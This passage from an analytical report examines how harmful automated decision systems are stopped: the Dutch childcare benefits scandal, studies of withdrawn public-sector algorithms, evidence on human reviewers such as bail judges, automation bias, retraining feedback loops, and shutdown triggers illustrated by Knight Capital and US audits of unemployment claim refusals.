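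Suppose 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign citizens apply, and 5% of the applications in each group contain an error. Because of the risk scores, officials check 100 applications from the Dutch group and 1,000 from the foreign group, and find 5 and 50 errors. If the developers retrain the model only on checked applications, the recorded error rate is 5% for both groups, and the new data give no reason to score them differently. If they count every unchecked application as correct, the recorded rates are 0.05% and 0.5%. Foreign citizens then look ten times as risky, and the next round of checks will concentrate on them even more.

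To find out which of these happened, investigators would need the rule for choosing training cases and the scores from successive versions of the model. The finding that the model used nationality doesn't depend on either, so the evidence for discrimination is much stronger than the evidence for amplification.

The model was also only one cause of the harm. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important part of the affair. Once officials had selected a family, parents who could not show that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs could lose the entire year's benefit and have to pay it back. For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing rule. Many Dutch parents therefore lost their appeals, whereas people in Australia and Michigan won theirs but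 the systems kept running.

The Council of State changed its position in October 2019. Persistent reporting by journalists and pressure from MPs then turned the affair into a national crisis. A parliamentary inquiry published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The tax authorities have since stopped using the risk model. On 8 May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling more generally because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

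*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) records that the government paid €30,000 to each family, but it overstates the model's role by describing the families as falsely accused by an algorithm. People also confuse the affair with SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. A court ended SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy.

### Studies of withdrawn systems

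Three notorious cases may not be typical of withdrawn systems. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab searched more widely, for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or canceled. They asked experts and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, and found 61 systems. They studied 12 of these in detail, including Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI, and interviewed 23 people.

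Half of the 61 systems were already in use when officials stopped them. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition, and the other 12 systems ended during development or after a trial. The researchers recorded every reason they could find for each decision, so the counts of reasons below add up to more than 61.

| Most common reasons for stopping | Systems |
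|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Officials most often stopped a system because they doubted whether it worked. The reasons for stopping overlap, and a newspaper story or a lawsuit may have prompted those doubts. This finding may therefore be consistent with the three cases above, in which officials defended their systems for years or stopped only under legal pressure. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had received investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

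The figure for legal action overstates the role of the courts, because nine of the 19 cases were city councils banning facial recognition or predictive policing. Councils can pass a ban before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit normally requires a person with a complaint.

A public body can also look for problems itself. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and their review informed the state's decision not to adopt the system. Such an evaluation costs much less than refunding hundreds of thousands of people, but it depends on officials being willing to hear that the system doesn't work.

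Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some used by private companies. Sixteen took place outside the United States. In 24 cases, at least one organization had abandoned the algorithm by the time of the study. These cases include PredPol, which some police departments kept.

In most of the 24 cases, the organization that developed or used the algorithm chose to stop. This could happen quickly once criticism became public. Oregon had spent four years on a tool for predicting child maltreatment and decided to drop it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. The state was also under pressure from a US senator, who had contacted it about racial bias.

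When courts or regulators forced an organization to stop, stopping took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Organizations that give in quickly rarely end up in court, so the court cases are mostly those in which the organization resisted from the start. The longer times therefore don't show that going to court slows things down.

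Organizations rarely repaired the harm even after ending a system, and most that had used an algorithm did not reopen its past decisions. Employers, for example, did not look again at rejected résumés. When Arkansas dropped an algorithm that had cut home care for disabled people, it paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs and nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew all the school grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. They had an alternative grade for every student, but an employer that rejected someone years ago may no longer have a job to offer.

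### The systems missing from the lists

Both studies depend on public information. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because enough material was available to reconstruct events. They also suspect that organizations had undisclosed reasons for stopping, such as pressure from shareholders.

A list of harmful systems drawn from news reports will probably omit any system whose staff corrected a mistake within a week. Suppose there are 100 faulty systems. Staff quietly fix 60 of them after a month, public campaigns end 20 after three years, and the other 20 remain in use because nobody has noticed the fault. A researcher who relies on news reports will find only the 20 that campaigns ended, and will conclude that faulty systems last three years and stop only under outside pressure. In fact, the 80 systems that were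 fixed or stopped lasted less than ten months on average, and staff corrected three-quarters of them without any campaign. The list also omits the 20 that are still doing harm, so it could make the overall problem look either worse or better than it is.

Johnson and colleagues included unsuccessful campaigns, which helps show why some campaigns succeed and others fail, but this does not reveal the systems that never attracted a campaign. The lists are good evidence of how a harmful system can survive successful appeals, but we cannot use them to determine how often this happens or which safeguard usually works.

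Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of their automated systems. A register would provide the missing total number of systems. For the public to learn about faults that agencies find and quietly fix themselves, the register would have to record those too, and agencies have little reason to disclose them unless required to.

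## Does a human reviewer correct the system's errors?

When Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings automatically, it assigned them to trained staff, and Australia's Ombudsman wants officials to be able to replace the aged-care tool's results. Both remedies depend on a person noticing and correcting the system's mistakes. For this to work, the reviewer must

- have relevant information that the system lacks
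- recognize when the output is wrong
- be free to depart from it
- have enough time.

If each of the four conditions holds for 80% of the system's errors, independently of the others, the reviewer will correct 41% of them. Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so counting only the errors they correct can overstate the benefit of review.

Much of the evidence comes from US courts. Judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a risk score, which predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these scores come from simple formulas, not modern machine learning.

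### Information and noise

A judge knows the recorded facts that the formula uses, such as age and past convictions, and also has information that the formula leaves out, such as signs of remorse. But tiredness or a defendant's manner can affect the judge's prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call the extra facts U and the irrelevant influences ε, for noise. A reviewer improves accuracy only if the benefit of U is greater than the harm from ε.

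Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless or might threaten a witness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

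A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one just by releasing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 83 with the lowest risk scores had gone free. The judge had detained some of those 83, and nobody knew how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is again the problem of selective labels. But cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the cases of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

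Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience and used the algorithm's own inputs in similar ways, but they differed in how they used the extra information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the report. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Extra information therefore helps only reviewers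 who know which parts of it matter.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favorable to the judge. In a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a formula's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data from the trial of this formula, the Public Safety Assessment, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and about 76% where the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not detectably change. Following the formula alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it than the judge did. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

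The two studies seem to disagree because they made different comparisons. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the Dane County formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. A harsher threshold leads to more unnecessary bail even if the formula ranks defendants well, and Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant. The trial is a good reason not to let that formula decide alone, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

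### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and check its output less carefully. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes London police who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. It also cites research showing that automation bias can persist after training and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

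*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to hiring advice of the kind that language models now give. It asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs from among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time, HR Dive reports. Some participants' choices shifted even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant. Bias was 13% lower among participants who first took a test for unconscious associations.

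The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, so the experiment does not show how biased real models are. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models screening résumés favored white-associated names in 85% of cases. Participants also had little reason to reject any particular recommendation because the candidates were equally qualified, and people may defer less when one candidate is clearly better. But reviewers often face the same difficulty at work. Each choice between two good candidates can look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone adds up many choices.

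Professionals who know about a bias may not correct it either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

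Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the fair and biased models about equally often, 55% of the time. Choosing at random would match the advice about half the time, so participants were far from deferring blindly, but they followed the biased model often enough for it to influence the results. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans to prefer German ones, even when the model did not use nationality.

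Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small check of an application that runs on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two people independently judged 60 outputs, 40 that had passed automated tests and 20 that had failed, without knowing which were which. They agreed on 83% of the outputs, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement because both approved most outputs.

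The published percentages imply that one reviewer rejected 12 outputs and the other rejected 6, with only 4 in common. The second reviewer rejected 10% of the outputs that had failed the tests and 10% of those that had passed, so that reviewer's judgments were unrelated to the test results. The tests checked things such as format and supporting evidence, while the reviewers judged the quality of the response, so either could have been right by its own standard. Two reviewers are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but the study illustrates how a high rate of agreement can hide it.

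Judges seem to defer less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, and at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that judges in Virginia appeared to use sentencing scores less over time. Judges are used to making these decisions without a score, which may explain the difference. These findings suggest that not all reviewers rubber-stamp a system's output, but judges' independence may not be typical.

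### Freedom and time

A reviewer can have the formal power to override the system but good reasons not to use it. For example, Australia's aged-care department planned to monitor its assessors' overrides. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on the Spanish data protection authority's website, questions common assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that the reviewer has the authority to decide. A later section discusses the European legal test of whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

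In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. The judges had the same legal powers before and after the vote, but releasing someone against the algorithm's advice was probably politically riskier before it.

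A recommendation can also make a decision safer for the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that recommendations provide information but also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame. The same protection could discourage a reviewer from correcting an error, because an override puts the blame back on the reviewer.

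In a company, the pressure may come from the employer. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study who took part in interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

Time is the least tested of the four conditions, as none of these experiments varied how long reviewers had. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided from the report before the hearing began. The judges who beat the algorithm worked in the same court, so good review is possible even when hearings are short, although short hearings limit what a reviewer can learn from the defendant.

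An agency has a reason to keep reviews short, since longer ones require more staff. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 refusals takes about 830 hours, or one half-time reviewer. At half an hour each, it takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. If the agency reports only that a person reviewed every case, readers can't tell how long the reviews took.

### Selective override

Selective override, in which reviewers depart from a system's recommendations more often for some groups than for others, can make outcomes unequal even if the recommendations are fair. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed systematically from the sentencing tool's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, these departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, while characteristics such as age and employment were associated with leniency.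 The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

A gap between groups can arise even when each reviewer treats them the same. Albright found that recommending leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Suppose one judge grants lenient bail to 90% of the people the algorithm recommends for it, and another to 60%, regardless of race. If the first judge sees 80% of the white defendants recommended for lenient bail and 20% of the Black defendants, and the second judge sees the rest, 84% of the white defendants will get it but only 66% of the Black defendants. Training the second judge to avoid racial bias would not close this gap, but having both judges agree on when to override the algorithm might.

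Selective responses can also benefit a group. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found preliminary signs that the score helped women avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions but made the judge stricter with men it rated as risky. Overall, the score had little effect.

The main argument for following a rule consistently is that unaided discretion can be very inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used a machine learning model to estimate the risk posed by defendants seeking bail. Judges released people with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk, not just the highest. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%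 without more detention, or detention by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

Judges in that study gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it reproduced their usual reasoning without their day-to-day inconsistency.

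A consistent formula can still be wrong. For example, it may overestimate women's risk of reoffending because it scores them the same way as men. Letting reviewers override the formula is most justified when they can see such an error and the agency will not change the formula. If reviewers mostly add random error, changing the formula will help more people than letting each reviewer decide.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

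Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some emphasize the official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people usually cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should reject.

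Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score but let judges consider it in sentencing because they could disregard it. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If the court did not trust the score to do that, the judge's discretion was not a good reason to allow it.

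Oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen the tool.

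Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms decide alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency explains in writing why its use is appropriate. It considers whether the use should be banned outright, how much discretion the decision needs, and how reliable the algorithm is. If people will oversee the algorithm, the agency must show that they can do so effectively and that the combination improves decisions.
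2. The agency publishes this report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm.

The tests would start with online experiments on members of the public, which are quick and harmless, and continue with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities. Green models the approval step on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

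On the interim results, the Dane County formula would fail this standard, because showing the judge its recommendations did not improve decisions. But the standard could also cause long delays for useful systems, while officials continue to make inconsistent decisions without them. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 high-impact uses, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Caputo suggests that courts should defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools to set standards, partly because one audit can support many decisions. An audit of the tool alone would not satisfy Green, who also wants evidence about the people using it.

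Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. One judge in ten beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He is more convincing on the narrower point that an agency should not count review as a safeguard until it has tested its own reviewers.

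### When approvals become training labels

Some developers could treat a reviewer's approval as proof that an output was right and use it to retrain the model. The reviewers then become part of the feedback loop, and their mistakes can change later recommendations.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of the errors and approve the other 80. The model's recorded accuracy is therefore 98%, but its true accuracy is 90%. Retraining fixes the 20 errors that reviewers caught, so the model makes 80 errors in the next 1,000 similar cases. If the high recorded accuracy makes reviewers less careful, and they catch only 10% of these errors, they correct 8. Recorded accuracy rises to 99.2%, while true accuracy is only 92%. Recorded errors have fallen by 60%, but actual errors have fallen by only 20%.

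Selective override can instead create a growing gap. Suppose two groups are equally qualified and a fair model recommends 60% of each. Reviewers reverse 5% of the recommendations in group A and 15% in group B, and the developers retrain the model to match the final decisions. If reviewers keep reversing the same percentages, the model's recommendations change as follows:

| Version of the model | Recommended in group A | Recommended in group B | Gap (percentage points) |
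|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Second | 57.0% | 51.0% | 6.0 |
| Third | 54.2% | 43.4% | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 51.4% | 36.8% | 14.6 |

The reviewers' bias does not increase between rounds, but each new model is trained on their earlier reversals, and the reviewers then reverse more recommendations. The gap would stop growing if they reversed fewer once the model matched their preferences. It would still not close, because the labels contain no evidence that the reversals were wrong. Developers need labels that do not depend on reviewers' reactions to the model, such as job performance or loan repayment, and they need them for some people the reviewers would have rejected.

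### Making review work

Reviewers add most when they have independent information. Someone who sees only the résumé the model scored, plus the score, can offer little more than a second opinion on the same facts. A caseworker who has visited the person may know something that wasn't in the model's data. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

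Human reviewers also need the authority to act on what they know, which means clear grounds for overriding the system and no penalty for a reasonable override. They need a way to report recurring faults to someone who can change the system.

An agency can test whether reviewers have enough time by adding practice cases with known errors to their workload. If reviewers catch 30% of these errors in five minutes and 70% in half an hour, the shorter review misses many errors that they would catch with more time.

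An agency has to compare outcomes to judge a reviewer's overrides, ideally after assigning cases to reviewers at random, because the number of overrides does not show whether they were good. This takes a lot of data. Each judge in Angelova and colleagues' study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. If 16% of those released commit misconduct, chance can move a judge's measured rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average harm from overrides. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify which ones. An agency should therefore be cautious about ranking individual reviewers, but it can learn from the pooled results which reasons for overriding tend to be sound.

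Finally, an agency can use the blind check suggested earlier for Australia's aged-care tool, in which some reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. Suppose reviewers who see the answer reverse 2% of refusals, while blind reviewers would approve 10% of similar cases. If two blind reviewers of the same file disagree only 3% of the time, ordinary differences of opinion are unlikely to explain the gap, and the reviewers who see the answer are probably deferring to it. Each sampled file needs at least two blind reviewers, because with only one, the agency could not tell a system error from a reviewer's unusual opinion.

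## Where must a shutdown path sit, and what should trigger it?

Even good reviewers correct one case at a time, so someone also needs the power to stop the system. The stop button is a small part of that power. Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 5% of them are wrong. The agency takes 60 days to detect the fault, 30 to decide to stop and 10 to shut the system down. By then the system has made 5,000 wrong decisions, and an instant stop button would have prevented only 500 of them.

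| Improvement | Days until the halt | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,000 |
| Instant stop button | 90 | 4,500 |
| One day to decide instead of 30 | 71 | 3,550 |
| 30 days to detect the fault instead of 60 | 70 | 3,500 |
| Faster detection and faster decision | 41 | 2,050 |

Delay causes more wrong decisions in a self-reinforcing loop. If monthly retraining raised the error rate by a tenth each time, the total number of wrong decisions would be about 5,600. Shortening any stage by ten days would prevent about 670 of them instead of 500, because the days saved come at the end, when the error rate is highest.

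### What each position stops

An agency can intervene at five points between a wrong decision and lasting harm.

| Position | What it stops | What it leaves running | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold adverse decisions before they take effect | Harm from wrongful refusals and cuts | The faulty system | Analogy with stock trading |
| Cut the link from decisions to retraining | Amplification through retraining | Existing errors, and loops through the inputs | Theory and simulations |
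| Suspend one class of decisions | Errors in that class | Errors everywhere else | Past cases and audit data |
| Halt the whole system | All new decisions, right and wrong | Past decisions and whatever acts on them | Past cases |
| Withdraw records and scores from other users | New harm through other institutions | Decisions those institutions have already made | Mostly argument |

A hold works best for people who already receive a benefit, because payments can continue while someone checks the decision. But it can be expensive. If an agency ends 500 benefits a day, each worth $50 a day, a 14-day hold costs $700 per person. If 10% of those cuts are wrong, the agency would pay $315,000 to the 450 people who were not entitled to it for each day's cuts, or $6,300 for each of the 50 people it protected. If 25% were wrong, the cost would fall to $2,100 per person protected. A hold that always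 applies is therefore easiest to justify where a wrong decision could do irreversible harm, such as eviction or missed treatment. The agency could extend the hold to everyone when the error rate looks high.

New applicants have no payments to continue, so a hold only makes them wait. They would need a provisional payment instead.

Cutting the link to retraining is much less disruptive because the current model keeps making decisions, so the agency needs no fallback. This stops the model from learning from its own decisions, but the 50 wrong decisions a day continue. It has no effect on a fixed rule like Robodebt's, and a frozen formula can still use inputs that its own earlier awards have lowered. The evidence for cutting the link comes from models of feedback and from simulations such as Ensign and colleagues' tests on Oakland data, not from a trial in a working agency.

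Suspending one class of decisions keeps the rest of the service going, as when Michigan ended automatic fraud findings but still used MiDAS to process claims. The agency has to know that the fault is confined to that class. Otherwise it may have to halt everything, which also stops correct decisions. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily decisions are refusals, and all 50 daily errors are wrongful refusals. A ten-day halt would prevent 500 wrongful refusals but delay 5,000 correct approvals.

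A halt also leaves the system's scores in other organizations' files. A wrong fraud flag, for example, can still affect someone's application to another agency. And if a vendor sold the system to several customers, the others can keep using it after one halts it. Johnson and colleagues report that PredPol renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. Another company, SoundThinking, later acquired some of its technology and was still maintaining versions of it in 2024.

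The failures in earlier sections suggest five requirements for a shutdown path, wherever the agency places the stop:

1. It can act before effects that nobody can undo.
2. It responds to signals that the loop cannot distort.
3. Someone who does not gain from the system's operation can order the halt.
4. A working fallback is ready.
5. The agency repairs past decisions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

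Stock trading provides a well-documented test of the first requirement. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US market regulator's order against the firm, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a setting meant to activate the new code activated an old function instead. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

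Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- Its system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.
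- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault arose after those checks. The SEC objected that the firm had no adequate control immediately before orders entered the market. The equivalent point in a benefits system is just before a payment stops or a debt letter goes out. A check on the data entering the model would miss a fault in the software that turns the model's scores into letters.

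The attempted repair also shows that restoring an earlier version of a model can be risky. The old version may depend on data or software that has since changed, so freezing the current version may be safer until someone has tested the old one.

The comparison with benefits is limited because Knight's losses showed up in its own accounts within minutes, whereas a wrongful refusal saves an agency money and leaves no visible loss. The case also shows that a legal duty to have controls does not ensure they work. The rule Knight broke had applied since July 2011, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is good evidence of why one firm failed to stop in time, but not of how often better controls succeed.

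### Emergency stops on machines

The European Union's machinery regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It exempts machines on which such a stop would not reduce the risk. It also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards rather than replace them. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of an emergency-stop standard, a single human action must be enough to trigger a stop, and people must be able to tell which machines it controls.

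Some of the regulation's other rules would also suit automated decisions:

- Where machines work together, the stop must also be able to halt linked equipment that would be dangerous if it continued. When an agency stops issuing debts, for example, it may also need to stop the separate software that collects them.
- Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. An agency could likewise require a separate decision before it resumes automated refusals.
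- Remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. A benefits system could stop issuing refusals if its latest audit was overdue.

The main difference from a saw, which is usually safe once stopped, is that stopping a benefits system can leave people without money for rent. Halting all payments would often fail the regulation's own standard for an emergency stop because it creates additional risks. Stopping only refusals and cuts would come closer to meeting that standard.

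### Why accuracy is a poor trigger

An alarm based on a system's own accuracy figures is unreliable because the records omit wrongful refusals and the system's decisions can help cause the outcomes it predicts. Measured accuracy can even improve as the harm grows.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 800 | 600 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 760 | 588 |
| Recorded accuracy | 95% | 98% |
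| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 272 |

An alarm set to go off when accuracy fell below 95% would never sound, although wrongful refusals have nearly tripled.

### Random audits

A better trigger is the random audit of refusals described earlier, whose results do not depend on who appeals. If a share p of the refusals is wrong and the sample contains n of them, the margin of error is about

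1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the earlier example, with an error rate of 10% and a sample of 400, this comes to 2.9 percentage points. A sample of 100 gives 5.9 points, and 1,600 gives 1.5. The total number of refusals hardly matters, so 400 cases are about as informative for an agency with a million refusals as for one with 10,000.

To turn the audit into a trigger, the agency has to decide in advance what result requires action. Suppose it tolerates a 5% error rate and acts if auditors find at least 30 errors among 400 refusals. The chance of a false alarm is about 2% if the true error rate is 5%, and the chance of detecting the problem is about 96% if the true rate is 10%. At half an hour per case, monthly audits would take about one and a half full-time reviewers.

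Over 12 monthly audits, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%, even if the error rate never rises above 5%. The agency could respond to the first alarm by holding refusals, and halt the system only if a second sample also contained at least 30 errors. The chance that both samples would give a false alarm is about 1 in 2,500, while a true error rate of 10% would still trigger the halt about 93% of the time.

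These figures assume that auditors recognize every error. If they recognize only 60%, a true rate of 10% will look like 6%, and a single audit will raise the alarm only about one time in eight. Auditors therefore need time and new evidence, not just the file the system used.

### A working audit of refusals

The United States has audited refused unemployment claims since August 2001. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that each state draws random samples every week. Over a year, these include 150 cases for each of three types of refusal:

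- monetary, when the person had not earned enough
- separation, which depends on why the person left the last job
- nonseparation, which covers other reasons, such as not looking for work.

Investigators then check the reason for each refusal using information from claimants, employers and others. The program was still running in late 2025, when the U.S. Department of Labor scheduled another round of results for December.

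The program confirms that a fairly small sample can give a useful estimate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Denied Claims Accuracy Rates Report* for one unnamed state in 2002 used between 178 and 195 cases of each type. It estimated that 11% to 14% of refusals were wrongful, with margins of error of 5 or 6 points.

That report also gives an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. Leaving them out reduced the monetary rate from 13.7% to 10.9%, but the separation rate only from 11.4% to 11.0%. This means about a fifth of wrongful monetary refusals and 4% of wrongful separation refusals had been corrected, though the samples are too small for precise comparisons. The full rate is the better trigger because it measures how often the system goes wrong, while the adjusted rate is more useful for planning repairs because it measures how much harm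 remains.

The audits have their own gaps. In the 2024 figures, investigators completed about 98% of the cases but had no claimant interview in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type of refusal. The audits also examine only the original reason for refusing a claim.

The definition of an error matters too. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that 97% of California's monetary refusals in 2023 contained some error, but only 26% were wrongful. In most of the others, the agency made a procedural mistake that did not change the result. If any error counted toward the trigger, a system like this would be constantly suspended, even in months when few people wrongly lost money.

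Results like these can also show whether suspending one class of decisions would help. In California, refusals where the agency had recalculated eligibility made up 28% of monetary refusals but 95% of the wrongful ones. In Georgia, cases the agency had not recalculated made up 89% of monetary refusals and 77% of the wrongful ones. Checking recalculated cases would therefore find most of the errors in California but less than a quarter of those in Georgia, where the main problem was incorrect wage records. The California estimate rests on only 39 recalculated cases, and some were recalculated during the audit, so the agency could not have identified all of them in advance. The figures also cover all refusals, not just automated ones.

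An audit can stop a system only if someone is required to act on its findings. O'Rourke shows that national rates of wrongful refusal have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011. Georgia's rate for monetary refusals was 35% in 2023. The Labor Department describes the audit program as a diagnostic tool, which helps find causes but does not impose an automatic limit.

### Other triggers

A file review works when investigators can establish the right answer from the law and the facts, but nobody can tell from a file whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A lender therefore needs to approve some applicants at random, and can base its shutdown trigger on their repayment rate.

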